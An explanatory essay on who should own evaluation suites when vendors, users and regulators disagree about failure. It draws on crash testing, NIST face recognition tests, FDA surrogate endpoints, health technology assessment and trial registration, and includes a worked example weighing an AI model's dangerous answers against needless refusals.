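# Who should own evaluation suites when vendors, users and regulators disagree on what counts as failure

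## What an evaluation suite is and what owning one involves

An evaluation suite consists of test items, the procedure for running them, the rule for scoring them and any pass mark. Buyers, makers and governments use suites to judge a product, usually against its rivals. In artificial intelligence, a suite is usually called a "benchmark". *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) describes AI evaluation as using specific metrics to measure how a system performs on a specified task and dataset.

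The parts of an evaluation suite are easiest to see in a mechanical test. From 2009 to 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, rated the strength of car roofs. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, engineers pushed an angled metal plate down on one side of the roof until it had crushed the roof by five inches, then divided the peak force by the vehicle's weight. A ratio of at least 4 earned a rating of "good", at least 3.25 "acceptable" and at least 2.5 "marginal"; anything lower was "poor". The roof of a 2010 Buick LaCrosse withstood 19,571 pounds, a ratio of 4.90, so it was rated good.

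Somebody had to choose the plate, the five inches and the 4. Owning a suite means holding some or all of six powers over choices like these:

- Defining failure, which means deciding what errors count and how heavily. IIHS counted the force that one side of a roof could bear.
- Setting the threshold, the score at which a result counts as a match, a pass or a failure.
- Holding the test material (the questions, photographs or specimens) and deciding who sees it beforehand. IIHS buys its cars from dealers, so a carmaker has no chance to send a specially prepared one.
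- Running the test.
- Publishing results, including the choice of how much to publish and when.
- Revising the test, up to and including retirement. IIHS dropped the roof test once virtually every vehicle was earning a good rating and a federal standard had come close to its own.

IIHS held all six powers over its roof test. Esposito and Zhang (2026) describe AI suites the same way in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, where the organisation that designs and maintains a suite decides which capabilities it measures, how to weight them, how hard the items are and when to retire it. But one organisation need not hold all these powers, and fields older than AI have divided them in quite different ways.

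### Three fields, three divisions

In American drug trials the company that makes the drug, known as the sponsor, runs the test. The regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), does not test drugs itself. According to FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, its physicians, statisticians and chemists review the data that the company sends and decide whether the benefits outweigh the known risks. The FDA also judges whether the trial used an acceptable endpoint, the outcome that settles whether the treatment worked, and whether a surrogate endpoint such as tumour shrinkage may stand in for how patients feel, function or survive. The sponsor proposes the endpoint, and under the procedure in FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) the two sides can agree on it before the trial starts, though agreement does not guarantee approval. Congress and the FDA share the threshold. The law requires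 "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, and the FDA says how much evidence that is. Its default used to be two adequate and well-controlled trials. In June 2026 it issued draft guidance that makes one such trial plus confirmatory evidence the default, as the law firm advisory Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains. The wording of the law stayed the same while the pass mark moved. (It had already moved some way in practice: BioPharma Dive counts more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 as having reached the market on a single pivotal trial.)

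Face recognition testing works almost the other way round. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, holds the photographs and runs the test, and vendors submit their algorithms voluntarily. According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), vendors hand over finished software, which NIST runs on its own computers. The software may neither learn from the test photographs nor contact an outside server. NIST then publishes error rates for each algorithm, of which two matter most. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of one person that it wrongly rejects. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020)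 states that naming a product implies no recommendation or endorsement. NIST does not say how low either rate has to be, so buyers have to set the pass mark. Buyers expect a NIST evaluation in many public and private contracts and require one in some, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*.

Crash testing has several complete suites, each with a different owner. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a US government agency, runs the New Car Assessment Program. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by car insurers, rates many of the same models on its own tests (IRMI, *Insurance Institute for Highway Safety*). Euro NCAP, a consortium whose members include governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, runs the European suite. All three rate cars, publish their protocols and borrow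 from one another. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) took most of a new pedestrian-protection test from Euro NCAP, including its injury limits, but set its own weights (50% for the head, 25% each for the upper and lower leg) and its own pass mark of 60%. NHTSA also gave up some control over testing. It conducted the tests for its earlier crashworthiness ratings itself, but for pedestrian protection carmakers will submit their own results and NHTSA will check selected vehicles.

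| Power | Drug trials (US) | Face recognition (NIST) | Crash testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining failure | Sponsor proposes the endpoint, FDA judges it | NIST chooses the error rates, buyers decide which matters more | Each rating programme |
| Setting the threshold | Congress in outline, FDA in detail | Buyers | Each rating programme |
| Holding the test material | Sponsor | NIST | Programme obtains the cars; the protocol is public |
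| Running the test | Sponsor | NIST | Programme, or carmaker with spot checks |
| Publishing results | Sponsor drafts the drug's label, FDA approves it | NIST | Each rating programme |
| Revising the test | FDA, within the law | NIST | Each rating programme; Congress can order changes at NHTSA |

When several organizations own evaluation suites in the same field, one suite may count an event as a failure while another doesn't record it. In crash tests where a barrier strikes the side of a car, NHTSA scores only the readings from sensors in the dummies. IIHS uses sensor readings too, but it also measures how far the car's structure is pushed into the cabin, because real occupants vary in size and don't all sit exactly where the dummy does.

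### What each party counts as failure

People want different things from a test, even before they disagree about its results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) sorts AI evaluation by who needs it. Engineers want quick feedback on errors, while buyers want to know which model suits their task. Operators and regulators want to know whether a system is ready for use and how likely it is to make consequential errors. Researchers want to know what it can do.

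Vendors tend to count the errors that cost them sales as failures, and they object to tests they cannot prepare for. In April 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers and their suppliers, asked NHTSA to delay the new pedestrian test and some other additions by at least a year, though it said it supported the additions themselves. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) lists the alliance's reasons: NHTSA had not yet published the pedestrian test procedure, carmakers might have to pay for the same testing twice, there was too little time to redesign vehicles, and a pass-or-fail result would give no credit for partial improvement. NHTSA accepted most of these points and moved the start from the 2026 model year to 2027. The complaints are reasonable for anyone who has to build to a test, but they all concern the cost and fairness of testing, and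 pedestrians would have raised different concerns.

Users count as failure whatever goes wrong in their own work, so two users of one product may want opposite things from it. For someone unlocking a phone, a false non-match is a nuisance that a second try usually fixes. Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) points out that when police search for a suspect, a high false match rate raises the chance of a false accusation, and a high false non-match rate makes the system ineffective because it misses known threats whose photographs are in the database. A vendor can tune one algorithm for either customer but cannot give both the lowest possible rate of the error they fear.

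Regulators answer to the public for harm they let through, so they tend to weight severe errors heavily, though how heavily varies. The FDA may accept risks in a drug for a life-threatening disease with no other treatment that it would refuse in a drug for a milder condition. It also acknowledges that it and the drug maker may reach different conclusions from the same data. More data may not help much then, because they may disagree about how much a known side effect matters.

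Some people who neither make, buy nor regulate the product are still harmed by its errors. They are easy to leave out of a suite because nobody is selling to them. Between 2001 and 2021, annual deaths among occupants of passenger vehicles in the United States fell from 32,043 to 26,325, while pedestrian deaths rose by 51%, from 4,901 to 7,388. NHTSA reports both figures and concedes that its ratings had focused largely on occupants. The rise could have many causes, so the figures don't show that the ratings were to blame. But for more than four decades a car could get top marks from NHTSA however badly its bonnet injured the person it hit. NHTSA brought pedestrians into its ratings partly because Congress, in a 2021 infrastructure law, told it to add information about vulnerable road users. Consumer Reports, which speaks for car buyers, applauded the result as long-awaited. A suite's owner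 can also include outsiders without being ordered to. IIHS did so when it rated headlights, giving demerits both for failing to light the road ahead and for dazzling oncoming drivers.

### How the weights pick the winner

In this invented example, two AI models receive the same 1,000 medical questions. Model A gives 10 dangerous answers and refuses 120 questions it could have answered safely. Model B gives 25 dangerous answers and refuses 20 such questions.

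If every error counts equally, Model B is better, with 45 errors against Model A's 130. But suppose one dangerous answer is as bad as 20 needless refusals. Model A's 10 dangerous answers and 120 needless refusals then give it a penalty of 10 × 20 + 120 = 320. Model B's penalty is 25 × 20 + 20 = 520 for its 25 dangerous answers and 20 needless refusals, so Model A is better.

In general, if a dangerous answer counts as *w* refusals, the penalties are:

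A: 10*w* + 120

B: 25*w* + 20

These are equal when 15*w* = 100, or *w* is about 6.7. Below that weight B wins, and above it A wins. Running the test again more carefully would not help to choose the weight, because the weight expresses how many patients should go without a useful answer to spare one patient a dangerous one. Whoever sets it therefore decides which model wins. B's vendor might sincerely think that about five is right, a regulator might say fifty, and each would then see its preferred model come first.

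A pass mark can do the same with less arithmetic. If a regulator allows at most 15 dangerous answers in 1,000, A passes and B fails. The results reverse if a hospital rejects any model with more than 100 needless refusals.

The mix of questions also acts as a weight, which is harder to spot because the total score doesn't show it. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 questions concern emergencies and produce all the dangerous answers, while the other 900 are routine and produce all the needless refusals. Model A then goes wrong on 10% of emergencies and about 13% of routine questions, and Model B on 25% and about 2%. If the suite instead had 500 questions of each kind, the same rates would give A about 117 errors and B about 136, so A would win even though every error still counts once.

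An owner can avoid deciding how to weigh the two kinds of error by publishing a separate count for each, roughly as NIST does with its two error rates. The buyer then has to weigh them. This suits a buyer who knows the consequences of each error, but it is less useful to one who wanted the test to settle the question, and it does nothing for the patient, who is not the buyer.

### Who makes AI suites today

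AI companies make many evaluation suites. Abdu and Jacobs find that AI evaluations come from academia, industry and government, and increasingly from non-governmental organisations, but they emphasise that firms which create and sell AI also play a key role in designing and promoting them. OpenAI, for instance, runs human and automated evaluations to check its models against safety policies it wrote. A vendor can hold all six powers at once over a test like that. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, has a safety leaderboard where visitors tick boxes for "Ethics", "Fairness" or "Privacy". The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, openly calls benchmarks "both technical tools and diplomatic levers".

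Commercial testers sell evaluation as a service, and a labour market has formed for people who write hard questions. Esposito and Zhang took pay data on more than a thousand credentialed professionals from micro1, one platform in that market. They judge that a small number of academic laboratories, industry consortia and individual organisations produce most of the suites used in serious comparisons of the leading models, and that most of these producers rely on employment, funding or access from the companies they evaluate.

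Governments play a smaller role. The US body is CAISSI, a Commerce Department unit called CAISI until autumn 2026. According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), CAISSI's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has stopped publishing its research.

None of these makers has the standing that NIST has in face recognition. Abdu and Jacobs trace part of the trouble to a confusion between evaluations and standards. A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something that experts work out and a recognised body usually approves. Other industries settle the standard first and then evaluate products against it. In AI the evaluations have come first, with little consensus about which suits which purpose, so a company can choose the ones that make its product look good. *Intelligent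 Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a study of tests for robots and other AI systems that act through a body, suggests that shared suites may eventually need steering groups or consortia to manage upgrades, retirement and the rotation of hidden tests.

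## Deciding what counts as failure: clinical trial endpoints

In a clinical trial, whoever chooses the endpoint decides what counts as failure. Suppose a new heart drug lowers cholesterol, leaves the number of heart attacks unchanged and makes patients' legs ache. The drug succeeds if the endpoint is cholesterol and fails if it is heart attacks or comfort.

Heart attacks and comfort are clinical endpoints, which matter to patients in themselves, while cholesterol is a surrogate. According to the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, American law recognises two grades of surrogate. A surrogate "known to predict" clinical benefit can support ordinary ("traditional") approval. One only "reasonably likely to predict" that benefit can support accelerated approval, which lets a company sell the drug while it runs further trials to confirm the benefit.

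The main attraction of surrogates is speed. Chronic kidney disease may take 10 to 20 years to reach the point where a patient needs dialysis or a transplant, so it is rarely practical to run a trial in early-stage patients until those events occur. A surrogate makes the trial shorter, smaller and cheaper, and patients may get a useful drug years sooner. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews in which more than half of all drug approvals by the FDA and its European counterpart were based on surrogates.

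### The arrhythmia trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system, and a ventricle may then contract before it has filled. These extra beats sometimes lead to ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping. Heart attack survivors who had many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs to suppress the beats, without verified evidence that the drugs prevented sudden death, as the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* recounts.

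The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the practice. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), its patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour and had mild symptoms or none. The investigators first tried the drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) on these patients, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats a drug could suppress to that drug or a placebo. So everyone who took a drug in the main trial had already succeeded on the surrogate endpoint.

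The investigators stopped encainide and flecainide early because too many patients were dying. In the final analysis, after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Fainting, angina, heart failure and other nonlethal events were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor without a control group would have had little warning. The investigators could not explain why the drugs caused more deaths.

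A mistaken theory may not have been the only cause. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* discusses Holman's argument that the episode was a case of massive sponsorship bias, in which the drug industry's financial interests shaped what doctors believed. If he is right, vendors influenced the definition of success long before anyone ran the decisive test.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have also read too much into CAST. The trial justified a warning for patients with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart, but doctors then avoided flecainide in other kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied. A bad result on a clinical endpoint, like a good one on a surrogate, applies most reliably to the kind of patient who was in the trial.

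### How researchers validate a surrogate

Validating a surrogate means gathering evidence that it predicts the outcome patients care about. Taylor and colleagues describe a framework that ranks this evidence in three levels and is widely used by the bodies that advise health systems on which drugs to fund. The table lists the levels from weakest to strongest, with extra heartbeats and the kidneys' filtration rate as examples.

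| Evidence | What it requires | Extra heartbeats | Kidney filtration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological plausibility | The surrogate lies on the path from the disease to the outcome | Extra beats can turn into fibrillation | Kidneys cannot fail unless filtration falls |
| Association in patients | Patients with worse readings have worse outcomes | Patients with more extra beats had more sudden deaths | Patients whose filtration falls faster have more kidney failure |
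| Association of treatment effects | In randomised trials, treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome | In CAST the surrogate improved and deaths rose | Close agreement across many trials |

Extra heartbeats were a plausible surrogate and were associated with the outcome, but they were still misleading. An association in patients can't show what will happen when a drug changes the surrogate. Extra beats might have been a sign of a badly damaged heart, in which case removing them would not repair the damage. A drug may also cause harm in a way that doesn't affect the surrogate.

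Researchers address this with trial-level evidence, in which each randomised trial is one data point. For each trial, they calculate how much the treatment changed the surrogate and how much it changed the outcome. They plot one against the other and fit a line through the points. R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for, so an R² of 1 would mean that the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on the outcome exactly.

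The kidney example comes close. The glomerular filtration rate measures how fast the kidneys filter blood, and its slope is the change per year. Researchers pooled patient-level data from 66 randomised trials and found a trial-level R² of 0.97 for the slope over three years, with a plausible range of 0.82 to 1.00. The fitted line also converts one effect into the other. The logarithm of the hazard ratio for kidney failure falls by 0.35 for each unit by which a treatment slows the yearly loss (a unit being 1 millilitre per minute, adjusted for body size). A treatment that slows the loss by 0.75 units therefore changes the logarithm by

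−0.35 × 0.75 ≈ −0.26

and since e^−0.26 is about 0.77, the hazard is about 23% lower. The line also passes close to zero, meaning that treatments with no effect on the slope had little effect on the outcome.

Few surrogates are this well supported, though the R² probably overstates the support slightly. Most of these trials counted a patient as reaching the clinical endpoint after dialysis, a transplant, a doubling of creatinine in the blood or a filtration rate below 15. The last two are themselves measures of kidney filtration, so some of the agreement comes from how the endpoint was defined.

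Even a well-validated surrogate may not carry over to a new kind of drug. Taylor and colleagues note that LDL cholesterol predicts cardiovascular deaths well for statins but seems to predict them less well for fibrates, another class of drug that lowers blood fats. There is also no internationally agreed minimum for how strong the association between surrogate and outcome has to be. Germany's assessment institute, IQWiG, calls a correlation of at least 0.85 high, equivalent to an R² of about 0.72. Statisticians can also calculate a "surrogate threshold effect", the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would predict a significant improvement in the outcome. This gives a sponsor a definite target, provided the judge accepts the trials used to calculate it.

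### How the FDA decides which surrogates count

A company planning a trial can start with the FDA's table of surrogate endpoints, which Congress required and which the agency updates every six months. Each entry names a disease, a group of patients, a surrogate, the type of approval it can support and how the drug works. Lower blood pressure can support traditional approval of a drug for hypertension, while more of the muscle protein dystrophin can support only accelerated approval in Duchenne muscular dystrophy. If confirmatory trials fail to show the expected benefit, the FDA stops accepting the surrogate for accelerated approval and leaves it out of the table.

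An entry doesn't guarantee that the FDA will accept the surrogate. The agency decides case by case, depending on the disease, the patients, the drug's mechanism and the treatments already available. Some entries also have conditions. A company can use bone density as the surrogate for an osteoporosis drug in men only after it has shown in postmenopausal women that the drug prevents spinal fractures, which are closer to what patients suffer.

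For a new surrogate, the FDA urges sponsors to request a meeting early in development, so the sponsor and the agency may have agreed on what counts as success before anyone else sees the trial. Outsiders complain that they can't check the reasoning. *Surrogate endpoints in cost-effectiveness analysis for use in health technology assessment* (Flight, Salih and colleagues, 2026) points out that the FDA's table of surrogate endpoints doesn't provide the validation evidence behind the agency's decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* counts more than 200 surrogates in the table and cites reviews that found insufficient evidence for many supposedly validated surrogates. At a National Academies meeting, Peter Stein, then director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, tried to explain how the agency judges that a surrogate is reasonably likely to predict benefit. Citeline's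 *'No Simple Formula'* reported that there was no simple formula, and some panellists asked for more openness.

The FDA can also put a disputed application to an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and vote. The agency doesn't have to follow the vote.

Accelerated approval postpones the dispute. The FDA approves a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, and the company must then run a confirmatory trial. The scheme grew out of the AIDS crisis, when patients were dying while trials ran, and the FDA approved some of the first HIV drugs because they raised the count of CD4 immune cells. It has since spread to cancer and rare diseases. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had gained 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of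 about three and a half months each.

Confirmation has been slower and less certain than the accelerated approval bargain implies. The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. The total had reached 333 by the end of June 2025, according to the FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025). An analysis of the 1992–2021 approvals found that half had converted to full approval, in a median of 3.2 years. The rest were not all failures, since some were still awaiting results. But in 2022 the health department's inspector general found that, of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had missed their original completion date.

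In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way when it grants accelerated approval, and to withdraw drugs faster. Companies must now report progress every 180 days instead of once a year. These reforms cover only accelerated approvals, which are a small share of all approvals. Surrogates support more than half of all approvals, so most drugs approved on a surrogate must have come through the traditional route, which treats the surrogate as already proven. If that judgement is wrong, there may be no confirmatory trial to reveal the mistake.

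In October 2025 George Tidmarsh, then director of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency would review past accelerated approvals and compare their surrogate endpoints with clinical outcomes (BioCentury, *CDER Director George Tidmarsh’s biomarker comments, in his own words*, 2025). Such a review could supply some of the trial-level evidence that many surrogates lack.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two large trials to see whether the drug slowed mental decline, and their results conflicted. In November 2020, the FDA's advisory committee voted against accepting the favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA still granted it accelerated approval in June 2021, using the reduction in amyloid as the surrogate endpoint.

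Three of the advisers resigned. Critics asked whether the FDA, which is partly funded by drug company fees, had worked too closely with Biogen. In 2022, two House committees published an investigation that raised the possibility that the agency had used accelerated approval to get around weak clinical results. Surrogates are normally used when clinical results are not yet available, but the FDA already had clinical results, and they were in dispute. People interviewed by Kaltenboeck and colleagues described this kind of "salvage option" as a sign that a drug is unlikely to earn full approval later.

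Biogen initially priced the drug at $56,000 a year per patient, and Medicare, the public insurer for Americans over 65, would have paid much of the bill. In April 2022 Medicare restricted its coverage of amyloid antibodies. If an antibody had only accelerated approval, Medicare would pay only for patients in approved randomised trials. Medicare couldn't revoke the FDA's approval, but it could decide that reducing amyloid wasn't a good enough reason to pay. The FDA lists Biogen's application as withdrawn in November 2024, without conversion to full approval.

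Aducanumab has been discontinued, but amyloid reduction is still in the FDA's table of surrogate endpoints for accelerated approval. A second antibody, lecanemab, received accelerated approval in January 2023 and full approval six months later. That supports the FDA's view that amyloid was worth the risk as a surrogate. It doesn't vindicate the decision on aducanumab, because one drug's success can't show that every drug that clears amyloid will help patients, or by how much.

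### Health technology assessment bodies

Many countries make this second judgement a formal step. Once a regulator has decided that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks and licensed it, a health technology assessment body advises whether the health system should pay for it. In England and Wales that body is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Assessment bodies consider whether the drug is better than existing treatment, and by enough to justify the price. They usually need to estimate its effects over a patient's lifetime, which is hard to do from a few months of laboratory readings.

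Their written rules are stricter than the regulators'. Taylor and colleagues found that agencies in six European countries all preferred evidence on the outcomes themselves and fell back on surrogates when that evidence was missing or immature. In Germany a company may present results on an unvalidated surrogate, but those results don't count as proof of added benefit.

Practice is looser, at least at NICE. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (Wheaton and Bujkiewicz, 2025) reviewed 47 of its cancer appraisals from February 2022 to May 2023. Eighteen appraisals used surrogate endpoints, 37 in total. Companies supported 11 of the 37 with evidence from randomised trials, 7 with observational studies and 12 with clinical opinion, and gave no evidence for the other 7. Only two of the 37 came with a calculation of how an effect on the surrogate would translate into an effect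 on the final outcome.

In one of those calculations, the company expected every 5 months added to median progression-free survival (the time before a cancer grows or the patient dies) to add about 8.7 months to median overall survival. Its drug had added 17.9 months of progression-free survival, which at that rate would mean about 31 months of extra life. Any estimate of the drug's value for money would therefore depend heavily on how reliable the conversion rate was.

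Weak evidence seldom led to refusal. NICE recommended the drug for routine use in 15 of the 18 appraisals that relied on surrogates, or 83%, almost the same as the 82% for all the appraisals reviewed. It sent two more to the Cancer Drugs Fund, a separate scheme that pays for cancer drugs. These figures don't prove that NICE ignored the weakness of the evidence, because the numbers are small and it may have dealt with some of its doubts by getting a lower price. But a sponsor seeing this record would have had little reason to spend money on validating a surrogate.

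A NICE-led study by Flight and colleagues helps explain the gap between rules and practice. They held discussions with 29 people from 20 assessment bodies and associated organisations. Participants thought that half or more of the submissions they saw now used a surrogate endpoint. The evidence usually reaches them in a form designed for a regulator, after the regulator has judged it, and they thought they probably couldn't contradict the regulator's conclusion. One described validating a surrogate as "almost like a submission in itself", and smaller agencies may not have the staff for it.

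Some agencies respond by paying for the drug for a limited time, perhaps three years, on condition that the company brings better evidence. This resembles accelerated approval, except that the agency controls the money. It works less well where an agency can't reverse a recommendation, and some participants worked under that rule.

### Bitopertin and the patients' case for earlier endpoints

A dispute in 2026 was about whether a surrogate endpoint was good enough for patients with no time to spare. Erythropoietic protoporphyria (EPP) is a rare inherited disease in which light causes severe pain because a compound called protoporphyrin IX (PPIX) builds up in the body. Disc Medicine, an American biotechnology company, developed bitopertin, a pill that lowers PPIX. In October 2025 the FDA gave the drug a voucher for a review lasting one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. The agency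 rejected the drug in February 2026.

The FDA's rejection letter (2026) shows where the agency and the company agreed and disagreed. The FDA accepted that bitopertin lowered PPIX and that there was "strong mechanistic and biological plausibility" for the biomarker, but it doubted whether the fall in PPIX would help patients. The reduction was about 40%, which the FDA called relatively modest, and nobody knew whether that was enough. In the two trials, patients' changes in PPIX also showed no association with how well they tolerated sunlight. In terms of the validation framework, the biomarker was plausible but lacked an association in patients. The FDA asked for a trial with a clinical endpoint and suggested that the company could finish the one it was already running.

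Disc Medicine (2026) called the issue "readily addressable", since that trial, APOLLO, was well under way and due to finish recruiting in March. Some financial analysts criticised the decision more bluntly. Truist Securities thought the drug had met all the key criteria for accelerated approval, according to BioSpace's *FDA Rejects Disc’s Rare Blood Disease Drug Amid Reports of Prasad’s Skepticism*. BMO Capital Markets didn't understand how the FDA had concluded that lower PPIX brought no benefit, though the letter had said only that a benefit was uncertain. BMO also complained of inconsistency, after press reports that Vinay Prasad, head of the FDA's biologics centre, had intervened in the review. BioCentury's *Disc setback deepens questions about FDA’s accelerated approval commitment* (2026) counted the decision among a growing number of refusals to approve rare-disease drugs on biomarkers.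 The FDA can change how it interprets "reasonably likely", as it can with "substantial evidence", without a change in the law, which makes it hard for a vendor to know what it has to prove.

Patients had a different complaint, which Wheeden makes in *Disappointed by the FDA's ruling on an investigational EPP treatment*. Her son starts to react after less than a minute in the light, and the only approved treatment is not approved for children. Trial participants had logged their time in the sun and described life-changing improvements, and she argues that "those voices are also real data". The more general case for earlier endpoints is that waiting also harms patients, and that a family facing years of pain may reasonably accept a larger risk that a drug doesn't work than an official would accept for them. A rare disease may also have too few patients for the large trials needed to validate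 a surrogate properly.

The reply is that patients can't consent to a benefit nobody has shown to exist, and that personal reports are weak evidence of one. People who know they are taking a promising drug may feel braver about going outside, and those it didn't help are less likely to write about it. The patients in CAST had good reason to trust drugs that reduced their irregular heartbeats. CAST is a weaker precedent here, though, because people with EPP can tell whether sunlight hurts, whereas nobody can feel a change in their risk of sudden death. Another worry is that once a drug is on sale, patients will not stay in a trial where they may get a placebo. This is one reason the FDA wants confirmatory trials in cancer to be under way before accelerated approval. APOLLO had already enrolled nearly all its patients, so the risk for bitopertin was mostly that they would drop out.

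In October 2026 Disc Medicine announced the results of APOLLO, which had randomly assigned 183 patients aged 12 or over to bitopertin or placebo for six months. *Bitopertin Meets All Endpoints in Phase 3 APOLLO Trial for EPP* (Smith, 2026) reported that bitopertin lowered PPIX by 41.4% compared with placebo. In the sixth month, patients on the drug also gained an average of 12.2 more hours in light without pain than those on placebo, or about 24 minutes a day. They had fewer painful reactions, but half reported dizziness, which was mild or moderate and usually passed. *Disc's once-spurned rare disease drug to get a second chance at approval* (Alvarado, 2026) reported that the company planned to apply again for approval by the end of the year and that its shares rose by more than 35%.

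So a reduction of about the size the FDA had called modest did go with a benefit patients could feel. If the FDA approves the drug by mid-2027, as the company expects, the rejection will have delayed it by more than a year. But patients, doctors and payers will know roughly how much extra time in the light the drug gives, which they could not have learned from PPIX. The FDA's doubt about the biomarker is only partly resolved, because the first results give averages for each group, which can't show whether the patients whose PPIX fell furthest gained the most. The next company with a drug that lowers PPIX may face the same question.

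### Core outcome sets

In the dispute over bitopertin, patients were mostly reacting to a decision. Patients can have a say earlier by helping to choose a core outcome set, an agreed minimum list of outcomes that every trial in a given disease should measure and report. Researchers usually begin by collecting candidate outcomes from past trials and from interviews with patients. Patients, clinicians and researchers then rate each outcome in several survey rounds, seeing the other groups' ratings before they rate again. The list is settled at a final meeting.

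In rheumatology, patients identified an important outcome that specialists had left out. In the early 1990s, specialists agreed on a core set of outcomes for rheumatoid arthritis that included swollen joints, pain and physical function. When patients joined the field's outcome meetings about ten years later, they said that fatigue, which was not on the list, was among their worst problems. The group later recommended that trials measure it. The specialists had been measuring what they could see and treat, and had not been trying to hide anything.

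A core set also makes trials easier to compare and makes it easier to notice when researchers drop an inconvenient outcome or swap it for another after seeing the results. Sponsors also have a reason to choose endpoints that matter to patients. People interviewed by Kaltenboeck and colleagues said one sign that a drug with accelerated approval will struggle to convert to full approval is a clinical endpoint that doesn't reflect patients' preferences.

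The patients' influence has limits. A core set is a minimum, so sponsors can add a surrogate as the primary endpoint and make the patients' outcomes secondary. Regulators don't have to adopt the set, and it doesn't specify how large an improvement has to be. For EPP, a core set might have led every trial to measure pain-free time in light from the start, but somebody would still have to decide whether 24 minutes a day is worth the dizziness and the price.

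## Fixing the measure before results are known

A party can abandon an agreement about what counts as failure once the results are known. Suppose a company and a regulator agree to judge a heart drug by whether it prevents heart attacks. In the trial, heart attacks are as common on the drug as on placebo, but patients on the drug spend fewer nights in hospital. If the company can then present hospital nights as the outcome it always meant to measure, it can report a success without misstating any numbers.

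Chance often supplies a consolation like this. Under the usual statistical test, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than placebo on any one outcome, and the same chance of looking significantly worse. If a trial measures 14 unrelated outcomes, which is about the average number for trials in leading medical journals, the chance that at least one of them favours the drug is

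1 − 0.975^14 ≈ 0.30

Real outcomes tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure. Even so, a company that can choose its outcome after seeing the results is much more likely to make a useless drug look useful.

### Registration and the primary endpoint

Researchers running a clinical trial have to name the measure publicly before they have results. They enter the trial in a register such as ClinicalTrials.gov, describing its purpose, the patients who can join and the outcomes. One outcome, or occasionally a few, is the primary endpoint, and the rest are secondary. Researchers can still change the entry later, but the register dates each version and keeps the earlier ones, so readers can see the change. A 1997 American law created ClinicalTrials.gov, and in 2005 the editors of leading journals began to require registration before they would publish a trial.

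Large American heart trials began to show benefits much less often at about the time trial registration was introduced. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 trials of drugs and supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

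Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If their investigators had been free to present that outcome as their main result, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop, and several other things changed in the same period. Outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier trials, while the NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later ones. Ordinary heart care improved, so new treatments had less to add. Journals also adopted stricter rules for reporting trials. Tougher comparison treatments are a less likely explanation, because about 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo.

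The endpoints changed too. On a rough classification of the outcomes Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a surrogate such as blood pressure, weight or artery wall thickness, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Ten of the 17 early successes were on surrogates. But among trials with clinical endpoints, the share showing a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the move away from surrogates can't explain the whole drop.

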